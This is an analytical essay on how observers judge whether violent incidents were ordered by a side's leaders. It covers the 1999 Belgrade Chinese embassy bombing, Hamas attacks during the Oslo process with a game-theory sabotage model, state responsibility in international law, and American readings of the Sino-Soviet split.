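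An intelligence officer in Washington therefore estimated the location of number 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, using a technique that soldiers learn for finding a rough position in the field. The officer drew parallel lines to the street from three landmarks with known addresses about a mile to the east (two hotels and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters) and assumed that the house number where each line crossed the street would match the landmark's. But the streets were numbered differently. The building that the officer picked was the Chinese embassy, about 300 meters from the directorate.

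The reviewers then checked whether any embassies stood nearby. Every database they used still placed the Chinese embassy in Old Belgrade, about four miles away, although it had moved in 1996. American diplomats had visited the new building, the phone book listed it, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the right address, but nobody had copied the address into the databases. The reviewers in Europe compared the target's coordinates with coordinates that a mapping analyst had already entered, so their check was circular.

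In July, Tenet told Congress in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (CIA, 1999) that the agency had held three meetings about the target and no one had asked how the officer located it. The file sent to the military didn't warn that the location was an estimate. Deputy Defense Secretary Hamre testified in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999) that senior officers would have questioned the location if the file had described the method used to find it.

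One intelligence officer did doubt the target. His usual job had nothing to do with it, but he heard about it by chance and remembered reading a few years earlier that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he phoned the task force in Naples. That evening he found information that supported him, but he left for a training course without passing it on. When he returned on Friday 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. He couldn't reach his first contact in Naples, and by the time he spoke to another officer, the bomber was on its way. The intelligence officer never suspected that the building was an embassy. According to Tenet, the people in Europe understood him to mean that it belonged to the directorate but might not be its headquarters.

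If this account is true, US leaders did not intend the bombing, just as Soviet leaders did not intend the shootdown of Major Anderson over Cuba, but the causes were different. General Grechko knew what the target was and ordered the shootdown without authority. The bomber crew over Belgrade followed its orders exactly, yet nobody in the chain of command had wanted to bomb the embassy. Organizational routines, the subject of Allison's second model, explain much of how this happened.

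### Why people in China thought it was deliberate

Chinese officials did not accept this. They said it was impossible that the United States did not know where the embassy was, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. A *China Daily* editorial reprinted in The Independent had already argued that the attack was "too smart" to be a mistake in identifying the target.

It is harder to tell what China's leaders believed in private. Their demands would make sense whether they were certain that Washington had ordered the strike or only suspected it and wanted leverage. Vice President Hu Jintao had endorsed the protests on television on 9 May, so the leadership would have found it awkward to announce a month later that the bombing had been a mistake.

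The evidence about students is better. For *An Angle on Nationalism in China Today*, Zhao surveyed 1,211 students at three elite Beijing universities in August and September 1999, after Pickering's visit. About 75% agreed that the bombing was a deliberate act of the US government, and 78% that it was a deliberate act of NATO or the US military. At least half must have agreed with both, so most students were not blaming a military acting outside its government's control.

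Only 3.8% agreed that the bombing was a "technical error". That figure probably understates how many doubted that it was deliberate, because the phrase could suggest a faulty bomb, whereas the Americans said that the bombs had worked and people had chosen the wrong building. But even when asked more directly, only 9% rejected the claim that the US government had acted deliberately.

In interviews, Zhao found that the students' conviction came first from their faith in American military technology. Five bombs had hit the embassy, so they concluded that it must have been the target. Many also rejected the explanation that the map was outdated. They said the site had been open ground four years earlier, so an old map would have given nobody a reason to bomb it. That was a good objection to Cohen's explanation in May, but it works less well against Pickering's, because the 1997 American map showed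 an unidentified building on the site.

Hostility to the United States doesn't explain very well why the students believed the bombing was deliberate. Those who knew more about China's earlier grievances against America were hardly more likely to believe it, although most students knew a good deal about those grievances, which makes a link harder to detect. One student who had stayed away from the protests assumed the Americans must have had a purpose in bombing the embassy, because he thought well of them. He wondered what the embassy had done to harm American interests, referring to a rumor that China had let the Serbs use the building as a military headquarters.

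The political scientist Peter Gries put more weight on history. According to the blog China Matters, he analyzed letters to *Guangming Daily*, the newspaper that had employed two of the dead journalists, and judged the protests genuine. He found that the protesters' anger had little to do with the Chinese media's suppression of President Clinton's apology, which many Americans supposed was the cause. Twenty years later he told the BBC, in a comment reproduced in the University of Manchester's *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy* (2019), that the anger made sense only because ordinary Chinese had been "socialised to resent the West". Zhao objects that people who write to a newspaper are not a representative sample, but his survey confirms that most students thought the attack deliberate and that their anger was real. The two findings are compatible if history explains how angry people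 were and the reputation of American weapons explains why they were so sure the attack was deliberate.

### The Observer and Politiken

In October 1999 the British *Observer* and the Danish *Politiken* reported that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. An unnamed NATO intelligence officer said the signals had stopped for 24 hours after NATO bombed Milošević's residence on 23 April, and had resumed from the embassy compound. A flight controller in Naples said the embassy had been correctly placed on a map of forbidden targets until NATO took it off. Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, said there was not "a single shred of evidence" for the story, and NATO also denied it, according to The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO*.

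William Arkin, a journalist and former Army intelligence officer who was sharply critical of NATO's bombing in general, looked into the *Observer*'s story and concluded that it was wrong, Salon (2000) reported. FAIR, an American media-watch group that had urged newspapers to pursue the story, objected that he had interviewed only American officers, while the *Observer*'s sources were mostly Europeans accusing the Americans.

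In April 2000, Steven Lee Myers of *The New York Times* published a longer investigation based on interviews with more than thirty officials. He found no evidence that the bombing was deliberate, but called the official story a "bizarre chain of missteps". According to FAIR's summary, the target came from the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, a small office that worked on the spread of weapons and had no experience of targeting or the Balkans. FAIR added that the division ran covert operations and that counter-proliferation officials had long fought Clinton's policy of engagement with China.

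FAIR's point bears on a theory that Pickering had tried to rule out in Beijing, that a few officials conspired to wreck relations with China without Clinton's knowledge. Pickering argued that no conspirator could have arranged errors in three separate places, some dating from 1997. His argument shows that nobody planned the whole chain of errors, but a conspirator would not have needed to. Someone who knew where the embassy was and that the databases had its location wrong could have submitted its coordinates as those of another target and let the checks fail, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

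Neither side has produced a decisive document since then. John Sweeney, one of the *Observer*'s reporters, called it "a murky story" in 2019, although he and his colleagues stood by their work, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. CCAS's *May 7 Marks the Anniversary of the "Mistaken" Targeting* recounts that a Serbian academic, Dusan Janjic, told the BBC that year that the Chinese military attaché had spoken openly to him about tracking NATO aircraft from the embassy. If he is right, the Americans had a possible motive, but his account doesn't show that the embassy relayed the Yugoslav army's orders or that anyone ordered an attack on it. The evidence favors an error, mainly because the claim of intent still rests on unnamed sources. If those sources were right, the people who accepted the American account made the opposite error and underestimated how coordinated the bombing was.

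### The argument from competence

The Chinese students argued that a military this capable doesn't make such mistakes. U. Alexis Johnson had reasoned similarly about Soviet missile crews in 1962. The argument depends on competence being a single quality that a whole organization has or lacks. The bombs and the bomber crew were extremely accurate, but a satellite-guided bomb goes to the coordinates it is given, even if they are wrong. One student thought the weapons found their targets by comparing them with photographs, in which case an old map could not have caused the error.

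Outsiders saw that the bombs were accurate, but not that the databases had been neglected. Tenet told Congress that database work was "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated", and often the first thing to go when resources were short. He also said the CIA had never before put together a target file entirely on its own. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999) reported that this was the only target the agency chose in the whole campaign. Critics found it suspicious that the agency's one target turned out to be the embassy, but a bad mistake might also be expected from an office doing an unfamiliar job without guidelines.

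A chain of errors also looks less likely than it is when people assume that the errors are independent. Suppose that five reviewers each miss a wrong location one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. But if they all look it up in the same database, and the database is wrong one time in ten, they will all miss it one time in ten. The American checks were closer to the second case, because the target databases and the no-strike list had inherited the same old address.

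Even a rare mistake had many chances to happen. Hamre said that American forces had attacked over 900 targets and caused unintended damage 30 times, and that the embassy bombing was the only known case in which planners had placed a legitimate target in the wrong building. If each of 900 targets independently had a one in a thousand chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one in the campaign was about 59% (1 − 0.999^900).

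An accidental strike on the Chinese embassy was unlikely, but so was a deliberate one, and the argument from competence accounts only for the first. A skeptic in Beijing could rightly point out that most buildings hit by mistake are not embassies. If one such mistake in a hundred would have hit the Chinese embassy, the chance of an accidental strike on it during the campaign falls to about 0.9%. But Washington also had reasons not to attack the embassy. Pickering pointed out that it needed China, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, to help end the war, and that Clinton had defended closer relations with China against heavy criticism at home.

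### What would tell an error from an order

Much of the evidence people argued about fits both explanations. The bombs would have hit the embassy accurately in either case. FAIR said that NATO never bombed the directorate afterwards. Other accounts dispute this, but even if it is true, commanders who had just hit an embassy had good reason to avoid a building 300 meters away.

Dated records from before the strike would be much more useful. The flight controller in Naples said that NATO had the embassy in the right place on a map of forbidden targets and then removed it, whereas Pickering said that the databases never had the right location. An authenticated copy of the no-strike list from March 1999 would do much to show who was right. The original target file would also help. Pickering said that the officer picked the building in mid-April, but the *Observer*'s source said that the signals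 moved to the embassy only after the raid of 23 April. If the file has the embassy's coordinates and a mid-April date, the building was a target before the alleged reason for attacking it existed.

The United States held nearly all of these records, so China had to rely on evidence that the accused government had selected, and a guilty government would also have denied the charge. The Soviets had been better placed in 1962 to check Kennedy's account of Captain Maultsby's flight. Chinese investigators could check some of Pickering's details, such as the house numbers on Bulevar Umetnosti, but this would show only that the method he described leads to the embassy, not that anyone had used it.

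The explanation also changed. By June Pickering had conceded that early American statements had been "confused and contradictory", and that the outdated map was only part of the cause. People may revise their account because they have learned more or because someone has exposed a lie. Many people kept focusing on the first version. Students were still arguing against the outdated map in late summer, and the Foreign Ministry had attacked the same point when state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal of Pickering, according to The Independent.

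The detail in Pickering's account also made it harder for skeptics to believe, because each missed call and unchecked database was one more unlikely event to accept, even as it made the account more complete. His admissions were some reason to believe him, since governments don't like describing their own incompetence, but a government that had bombed an embassy on purpose would much rather look incompetent than admit the attack was deliberate.

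### Apology, compensation and discipline

In the first two days, American and NATO leaders expressed "regret" and said the bombing of Yugoslavia would continue. Most of the students Zhao studied did not think this response was serious. Clinton apologized repeatedly afterwards, including by telephone to President Jiang Zemin on 14 May. By then China had suspended military exchanges and talks on arms control and human rights. Susan Shirk, a State Department official, said on 20 May that China had stopped cooperating "in pretty much every area", according to USIA's *5/20 DAS Susan Shirk Worldnet on U.S.-China Relations* (1999).

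The two governments found it easier to agree on compensation than on the cause of the bombing. The United States agreed in July to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and in December to pay $28 million for the building, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. China paid for the damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. Pickering had offered the payments to the victims *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting a legal duty to pay. China accepted the money, but the ministry's account still refers to "the so-called mistaken bombing".

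The CIA fired one officer, according to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*, but this didn't settle the matter either. Firing one officer might be a reasonable penalty for a careless mistake, but someone who believed that Washington had ordered the attack would think a subordinate had taken the blame while the people responsible went free. A harsher punishment might not have helped, since it could have looked like an admission of a crime.

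Zhao's students were less hostile than their answers about the bombing might suggest. Asked to rate eight national goals, they put opposing international hegemony last, well behind economic development. But War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade* (2019) found that most people in China still regarded the strike as deliberate, while Americans had largely forgotten it.

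## Bombings during the Oslo peace process and leaders who cannot control their side

The attacks over Cuba and Belgrade came from a government's own forces. A leader's control is even harder to judge when the attackers belong to a rival organization that wants him to fail. Israel faced this problem between 1993 and 2001, while negotiating with Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). In the first Oslo accord, signed in September 1993, Israel agreed to withdraw its troops from the Gaza Strip and the West Bank city of Jericho and let Palestinians govern there. Arafat agreed that the PLO would stop terrorism. Two Islamist groups outside the PLO, Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad, opposed the accord and kept attacking Israelis.

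After an attack, Israelis had to judge whether Arafat had been unwilling or unable to prevent it. An unwilling leader will probably break other promises too, so giving him territory is dangerous. It may still be worth dealing with a leader who is unable to stop the violence, although his promise to stop it is worth less.

An Israeli could believe that Arafat was unwilling to stop Hamas without believing that he gave it orders. He might have let attacks happen because they put pressure on Israel. An Israeli who believed this wasn't necessarily making the unitary-actor error, but did have to assume that Arafat could have stopped Hamas. People who see an adversary as more centralized than it is will tend to overrate its leader's power to stop attacks.

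Whether a leader is unable or unwilling to control his side depends partly on how much risk one thinks he should take. Arafat could presumably have arrested more militants in 1994, but a harsh crackdown might have driven Palestinians away from him and towards Hamas.

### A model of sabotage

The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to ask why extremists can wreck some peace processes but not others. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), later explained the reasoning in words. It involves a government, the moderates who lead the other side, and extremists on that side who want the talks to fail. In outline, events run in this order:

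1. The government and the moderates negotiate a deal. The moderates know whether they mean to keep it, but the government doesn't.
2. The extremists try to attack, and the moderates decide how hard to suppress them.
3. The government sees whether an attack happens, but sees little of what the moderates did to prevent it. It revises its trust in them.
4. The government goes ahead with the deal or abandons it. If it goes ahead and the moderates were lying, they can resume the fight from a better position.

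The main result is that an attack is most likely to derail the deal when the government's side believes the moderates are strong. Strong moderates who fail to prevent an attack probably didn't try to, while weak ones could easily have tried and failed.

A simplified version with invented numbers, which is not the game in the 2002 article, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the government puts the probability that the leader is trustworthy at 0.7. An untrustworthy leader leaves the militants alone, and an attack then occurs with probability 0.9. A trustworthy leader tries to stop them. If he is strong, an attack occurs with probability 0.2, and if he is weak, with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the government's trust after an attack:

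Strong leader: 0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.34

Weak leader: 0.7 × 0.8 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67

| The government thinks the leader is | Trust before | After an attack | After no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Suppose also that the government would lose as much from a broken deal as it would gain from one that holds, so it goes ahead only if its trust is at least 0.5. If the leader is weak and the government knows it, its trust after the attack is about two-thirds and the deal survives. If he is weak but the government thinks he is strong, its trust falls to 0.34 and it abandons the deal. Its reasoning from the attack is correct, and its only mistake is overestimating how much the leader controls.

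The extremists can take advantage of this. If the attack probabilities are their chances of success when they try, and trying uses up money and men, they have no reason to attack when everyone considers the leader weak. They would succeed 83% of the time, but the deal would survive. When everyone considers the leader strong, they would succeed only 41% of the time, but any success would end the deal, so they try if ending the deal matters enough to them. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither the government nor the extremists could do better by changing strategy alone.

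Whether one attack ends the deal also depends on the government's initial trust. If the government thinks the leader is strong, an attack ends the deal when initial trust is between 0.5 and about 0.82. If it thinks the leader is weak, the range is only 0.5 to 0.53. Above these ranges the deal survives, which fits Kydd and Walter's remark that two sides with high mutual trust can carry out a settlement despite continuing attacks.

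A government that isn't sure how strong the leader is should also learn something about his strength from an attack. If it initially thinks he is as likely to be strong as weak, the probability that he is strong, assuming he is trustworthy, falls from 50% to 20% after an attack. A government already certain that he controls his side can't learn that he may be weak, so it will see each further bombing only as more evidence of bad faith.

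In the simplified version, an untrustworthy leader never cracks down, perhaps because he wants to keep the militants for later use. But a leader who planned to cheat might well suppress them until Israel had withdrawn. If the government suspects this, a period without attacks should reassure it less than the last column of the table indicates.

### Six waves of attacks

*Sabotaging the Peace* applies the model to the Israeli-Palestinian talks. The case study covers six waves of Hamas attacks, each close to an agreement or an election.

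| Attacks | Event nearby | Arafat's apparent control | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1993 | First Oslo accord | He did not yet govern any territory | Both sides began to carry out the accord |
| April 1994 | Cairo agreement on Gaza and Jericho | 35% of Israelis thought the PLO could control terrorism there | Israel and the PLO signed in May |
| October 1994 | Israel's peace treaty with Jordan | He lacked full control of most Palestinian towns | Israel and Jordan signed |
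| February–March 1996 | Israeli election in May | He had just won 88% of the vote in the first Palestinian election | Support for the talks fell sharply and Labor lost |
| July–October 1998 | Wye agreement | He had done more against Hamas since 1996 | Israel and the Palestinians signed |
| From December 2000 | Israeli election in February 2001 | Israelis thought he had nearly full control of the streets | Labor lost heavily |

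In the first wave, four bombs killed three Israelis, but Arafat and Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin kept meeting. Just before the signing, three-quarters of Israelis had told pollsters that they expected the accord to increase violence, although most supported it. Foreign Minister Shimon Peres used to say that Israel wanted complete effort from the PLO but didn't expect complete success. Few Israelis believed that Arafat was in control, so an attack could not weaken that belief much.

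By early 1996, Arafat no longer seemed to risk his position by moving against Hamas, because turnout in the Palestinian election in January had been highest in Gaza, where Hamas was strongest. Hamas began a series of suicide bombings on 25 February that killed dozens of people within two weeks. Israeli support for the peace process fell further between February and May than at any other time in the period. Peres, who had become prime minister after an Israeli extremist assassinated Rabin, lost the election to Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the accords. Kydd and Walter argue that the bombings worked because Israelis had concluded that Arafat could crack down on Hamas but didn't want to.

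The relative quiet between October 1994 and February 1996 also fits the model. Rabin trusted Arafat enough to continue negotiating and didn't think he was strong, so Hamas had little to gain from attacking. In September 1995 the negotiators reached another agreement on transferring powers in the West Bank, despite what the Washington Institute, an American research center, describes as numerous attacks by extremists on both sides.

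### How good is the test?

The polls are the most useful part of this evidence because some of them asked Israelis directly about Arafat's control. In the Cuban and Chinese cases, observers' estimates of the other side's discipline mostly have to be inferred from what they said about an incident. But the evidence covers only six waves of attacks in one conflict, and most of them have other explanations.

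The 1996 bombings were much deadlier than those of 1993, so they might have done more political damage whatever Israelis thought of Arafat. Deadliness can't be the whole explanation, because a Hamas bomber killed 22 people on a Tel Aviv bus in October 1994 and Israel still signed a peace treaty with Jordan soon afterward. But the treaty's survival is weak evidence about the model, because Israelis could distrust Arafat and still trust King Hussein.

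Hamas may also have attacked for revenge. In January 1996 Israel had killed Yahya Ayyash, a Hamas bomb-maker nicknamed "the Engineer", and the April 1994 bombings followed an Israeli settler's massacre of 29 Muslims at prayer in Hebron. The case study disputes this explanation using event data for 1991 to 1995, which show Israel answering Palestinian cooperation and conflict in kind, but not Palestinians answering Israel's. The data can't rule out revenge for Ayyash because they end before Israel killed him. They also count the PLO, the Palestinian Authority (Arafat's new government), Hamas and other groups as a single actor called Palestine, even though the case study's theory is about divisions among Palestinians. If Hamas retaliated while the PLO kept negotiating, the combined record could show no retaliation.

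A third possible motive is what Kydd and Walter call outbidding, in which a group attacks to show its own public that it is more committed than its rivals. Hamas was competing with Fatah, Arafat's faction within the PLO, for Palestinian support. Even if such an attack wasn't aimed at the talks, it could damage Israeli trust just as badly.

The attacks of 1998 fit the model poorly. Israelis should by then have thought Arafat fairly strong, yet ten attacks between July and October didn't prevent the Wye agreement. The case study attributes this to Arafat's better record, Netanyahu's need to satisfy voters who wanted progress, and the agreement's provisions for monitoring. All three reasons are plausible, but the model didn't predict the outcome if it needs them added afterward. The case study also explains the quiet before the Camp David summit of July 2000, by claiming Hamas had learned that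 violence would not deter a determined dovish prime minister. It is hard to say what would have counted against the model if both attacks and quiet near a negotiation count in its favor.

The electoral results are also hard to attribute to Hamas. Peres lost by less than one percentage point, so the bombings could easily have decided the election, but so could many other factors. The attacks that began in December 2000 came during a wider Palestinian uprising, which the case study acknowledges played a major role in destroying Israeli trust. The 1996 defeat slowed the talks but did not end them, since Netanyahu himself signed an agreement at Wye, as Oxford University Press' *The Israeli–Palestinian Conflict Since Oslo* recounts.

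Some critics object that most of these models assume Israel was ready to withdraw if it could get security, which leaves Palestinian factions as the explanation for why the peace failed. Palestinians also had to judge whether Israeli leaders could restrain the settlers and whether they wanted to. We can't learn how often that judgment was wrong from a model in which only one side is uncertain.

None of this shows whether Israelis overrated Arafat's control in 1996. Attacks fell considerably between May 1996 and July 1998, while he was doing more to prevent them. That suggests he could have done more earlier, and that the Israelis who blamed him in March were at least partly right. But Hamas also had less reason to attack once Netanyahu was in office and the talks had stalled, which could explain the same decline. The belief in early 2001, during a popular uprising, that Arafat had almost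 full control looks more like a mistake. By then, Israelis did have other grounds for distrusting him, including his release of jailed Hamas members, which was better evidence of his intentions than a bombing.

An increase in violence after an agreement can even be a sign that the moderates are sincere. If they leave the armed struggle, the people still fighting will be more extreme on average. ETA, the Basque separatist organization, split in the late 1970s over whether to take part in Spain's new democratic politics, and the more extreme faction stayed out.

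### Holding leaders answerable anyway

There is a good case for holding leaders answerable even for attacks they didn't order, because their control depends partly on what they do to acquire it. If a leader can always excuse himself by pleading weakness, he has little reason to build a reliable police force or disarm militias, and some reason not to.

Suppose a crackdown would reduce the chance of an attack from 80% to 30%, but would make the leader lose 4 units of whatever he cares about. If he faces a penalty only when someone proves that he ordered an attack, he gains nothing by cracking down on attacks he didn't order. If he faces a penalty for every attack, cracking down is worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 8 units, because it reduces his chance of being penalized by 50 percentage points.

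Answerability also removes the protection of *deniability*, the ability to benefit from an act while plausibly denying any part in it. Kydd and Walter mention death squads that had links to the armed forces but didn't necessarily obey the head of government, and they note how hard it is to tell an independent group from a covert agent of the state. A government that secretly runs such a group wants its victims to make the opposite error and see the group as independent. If the government must answer for the group's killings either way, it gains much less from the pretense.

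This argument fails when the leader can't do much. If a crackdown would reduce the chance of an attack only from 80% to 75%, the penalty in the example would have to exceed 80 units to make the crackdown worthwhile for him. A smaller penalty would hurt him without changing what he does, and might weaken him further. The type of penalty also matters. If Israel responds to a bombing by canceling the deal, Hamas gets what it wanted, and holding the leader answerable helps the people it was supposed to restrain. Demanding particular arrests or compensation for victims puts pressure on the leader without letting the bombers end the deal.

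A government can also hold the leader responsible for his effort, as Peres said he wanted to, but then it needs a way to observe it. The Wye agreement made Israel's withdrawal from another 13% of the West Bank depend on Palestinian steps such as collecting weapons and arresting suspects, and assigned the CIA to check them. In terms of the model, the monitors gave Israelis evidence about Arafat's intentions that didn't depend on whether a bomb went off, but this helped only insofar as both sides trusted the CIA's reports.

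### The rule in international law

International law has long held that a state can be responsible for acts it did not order. Under Article 7 of the articles on state responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, the conduct of a state organ acting in that capacity counts as an act of the state "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". This covers a border guard who fires on a foreign patrol against orders. It generally doesn't cover a soldier on leave who hits a foreigner in a private quarrel, because he isn't acting in an official capacity.

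In an older case, from 1914, two officers in Mexico took a Frenchman named Jean-Baptiste Caire to a barracks and shot him after he refused to give them money. Nobody supposed that the Mexican government wanted this, but a claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the men had acted as officers and used the means their position gave them.

The rule makes sense because foreign governments seldom have access to another state's internal instructions. If disobedience were a complete defense, any government could produce an order after the fact to show that its official had disobeyed. The state also chose and armed the official, so it is better placed than the victim to prevent the abuse.

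Article 7 settles only whether an act is attributed to a state. Whether the act broke an obligation is a separate question, and an official's disregard of his instructions may matter there. Under this rule, the shootdown of Major Anderson would be a Soviet act even though General Grechko fired the missile without authority, but that would give Kennedy no reason to think Khrushchev had ordered it. A government can therefore demand an apology or payment from another state while believing that the act surprised that state's leaders too. It would be a mistake to treat the legal finding as evidence of a plan and retaliate on that basis.

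Hamas was not an organ of Arafat's administration, so Article 7 would not have covered the bombings even if the law had treated that administration as a state. A state can still be responsible for its own failure to restrain private attackers. The International Court of Justice drew this distinction in its 1980 ruling on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. Kydd and Walter also count the seizure, in November 1979, as an attempt to sabotage better relations. Three days earlier, Iran's moderate prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, had met the American national security adviser and been photographed shaking hands with him. The court did not find enough evidence that the militants had acted for the state when they first attacked, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The court treated the occupation itself as an act of the Iranian state from the time Ayatollah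 Khomeini endorsed it and decided to continue it.

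## American views of the communist bloc and the Sino-Soviet split

In the early Cold War, many Americans doubted that communist governments were really independent of one another. They described international communism as a *monolith*, in which every communist party and state took its orders from the Kremlin. China was the hardest case to reconcile with this belief, because it signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in February 1950 but was openly hostile to it by 1963.

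The historian Marc Selverstone traces the idea of a communist monolith in *Constructing the Monolith* (2009). Four other scholars debated the book with him in *Passport* (2010), SHAFR's newsletter for historians of American foreign relations. Communists had promoted the idea themselves, so someone who believed it could simply have been taking Soviet leaders at their word. In 1923 Grigory Zinoviev, who ran Moscow's organization of foreign communist parties (the Comintern), said it was sometimes necessary to cut off a large part of the party to achieve "a single monolithic Communist Party".

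### From Tito to Korea

In June 1948 the Cominform, which had replaced the Comintern, expelled Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, had quarreled with Stalin over who would run the country. The break surprised Western governments because Tito was among the most doctrinaire communists outside the Soviet Union. That same month, the CIA still regarded southeastern Europe as solidly under Moscow's control.

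George Kennan, who headed the State Department's planning staff, soon drafted a telegram to American missions saying that Tito's break with Moscow might have shattered the Kremlin's "aura of mystical omnipotence and infallibility". Officials began to discuss a *wedge strategy* of encouraging communist states to leave the Soviet camp. In 1949 the United States let Yugoslavia buy a steel mill and lent it $20 million.

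Two State Department officials, Ware Adams and John Paton Davies, argued that year that describing the communist bloc as a monolith helped Stalin make it one. If Washington treated every communist government as a Soviet agent, a government that was unhappy with Moscow would gain nothing by breaking with it.

But the next events seemed to show the bloc growing tighter. Mao Zedong's communists won the Chinese civil war in October 1949 and signed the treaty with Stalin four months later. In April 1950 NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, referred to a "Soviet-directed world communist party". When North Korea invaded the South that June, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and his Republican adviser John Foster Dulles accused Moscow of coordinating the attack. By then Senator Joseph McCarthy was accusing the State Department of harboring communists, so any official who publicly distinguished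 between communist states was taking a risk.

### What Soviet records show about Korea

Acheson and Dulles were largely right about the invasion. Soviet telegrams that Russia released in the 1990s, many translated by the historian Kathryn Weathersby, show that the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin for permission to attack and that the Soviet leadership refused him in September 1949. Stalin changed his mind early in 1950 and approved the plan when Kim visited Moscow that April, on condition that Mao also agree. Mao did so in May. Soviet officers helped plan the offensive, and Soviet pilots later flew MiG fighters in the war.

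The attack was therefore a coordinated act by three governments, and it could hardly have happened without Stalin. But it was Kim's idea, and he had lobbied for it for more than a year. He needed Stalin's consent, but he was not acting on Stalin's orders.

That difference mattered a few months later, as American troops advanced towards the Chinese border. On 12 October 1950 the CIA judged that full-scale Chinese intervention was not probable that year, "barring a Soviet decision for global war". Chinese troops began crossing into Korea a week later. P. K. Rose, writing in the CIA's own journal in 2001, blamed the mistake on the belief that Moscow controlled its allies' decisions and did not want a world war. Stalin did press Mao to send troops, but Mao had his own reasons to fear an American army on his border, and he hesitated before agreeing. The unitary-actor error usually makes an adversary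 look more menacing, but here it made China look safer because American analysts were judging China's intentions by Moscow's.

### How analysts inferred a quarrel

A few CIA analysts began to suspect trouble between Moscow and Beijing as early as 1952, mainly from reading newspapers and listening to broadcasts. Harold Ford, who was one of them, tells their story in *The CIA and Double Demonology* (1998). He describes a dispute that his own side won, but he quotes many of the documents.

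The analysts compared Soviet and Chinese publications on the same subject. In June 1951, on the Chinese party's thirtieth anniversary, Chinese writers claimed that Mao had made a new contribution to Marxist theory and that his methods suited revolutions throughout the colonial world. The Soviet response was cool. In a 1953 study, Philip Bridgham, Arthur Cohen and Leonard Jaffe predicted that if the two governments fell out, the first sign might be a disagreement over theory.

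Silence was also a clue to the dispute. In 1958 Chinese leaders presented their new communes, which merged villages into huge collective farms, as a momentous event in world history, while senior Soviet officials said nothing about them. At other times each side attacked the other through a substitute. In April 1960 the Chinese journal *Red Flag* published "Long Live Leninism", which criticized only Tito by name, so many observers doubted that it meant anything new for relations with Moscow. Bo Yibo, a senior Chinese official, confirmed in his memoirs that the target was the Soviet Union.

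CIA's *Sino-Soviet Relations*, a declassified text, interpreted the two powers' dispute over the correct reading of Lenin as an argument over who set policy for the bloc. It compared ideology, which communists used to express that argument, to the binary symbols that computers use. The analysts also expected a conflict because of the two countries' history. Tsarist Russia had taken more than 500,000 square miles that China claimed, and in the years before Mao won power, Moscow had given his enemy, Chiang Kai-shek, far more military aid than it gave Mao.

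Other experts read the same articles and speeches and concluded that the alliance was sound. ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA* quotes the China scholar Allen Whiting, who in 1955 listed the disagreements that had come up since the treaty and judged them too far from the center of Chinese policymaking to threaten the alliance. He later changed his mind. At a meeting in 1960, some of the CIA's specialists in communist doctrine told Ford and his colleagues that people who saw a clash of national interests had "19th-century minds". They said that communist theory distinguished antagonistic contradictions from non-antagonistic ones, and that the Sino-Soviet disagreements were non-antagonistic.

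The formal estimates that the American intelligence agencies wrote together changed slowly:

| Date | What the agencies concluded |
|---|---|
| September 1952 | China was not "directly and completely controlled by the Kremlin" |
| January 1956 | Nothing would significantly weaken the alliance through at least 1960 |
| July 1959 | Differences were growing, but the two had "no feasible alternative" to the alliance |
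| August 1960 | Discord had increased sharply, but cohesion would remain stronger for five years |
| December 1960 | The two were unlikely to resolve their basic differences |
| February 1962 | The chance of avoiding a split that year was no better than even |

Better evidence explains the change in late 1960. In July Moscow ordered its technical experts to leave China within a month. Western intelligence services also obtained copies of angry letters that the Soviet and Chinese parties had sent to other communist parties, and learned that Khrushchev had denounced the Chinese as "madmen" who wanted war. The private letters were harsher than anything in print, which supported the analysts who had seen signs of a dispute in the published articles.

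The cautious reading was reasonable before 1960. Ford concedes that there had been little hard evidence of a split and that he and his colleagues "happened to be correct". The alliance also functioned for most of the 1950s, so anyone who acted in 1952 as if it were already broken would have been wrong.

### The theory that the quarrel was staged

In December 1959, Vice President Richard Nixon asked whether Khrushchev might be trying to create the appearance of differences with China. Richard Bissell, a senior CIA officer, assured the National Security Council that the agencies unanimously thought the strains were genuine. But Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, persistently promoted the suspicion, and James Angleton, the powerful head of the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff, also supported it.

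Golitsyn set out the theory at length in *New Lies for Old* (1984), which the blog Exploring Real History (2018) has reposted. He claimed that the leaders of all the communist states, including Yugoslavia, had settled their differences by the end of 1957, and that their later quarrels were deceptions they had planned together to make the West relax. According to a scathing review in Lobster, a British magazine about intelligence and politics, he counted among these deceptions the Chinese split, Albania's and Romania's breaks with Moscow, and even the Prague Spring, the Czechoslovak reform movement that Soviet tanks crushed in 1968.

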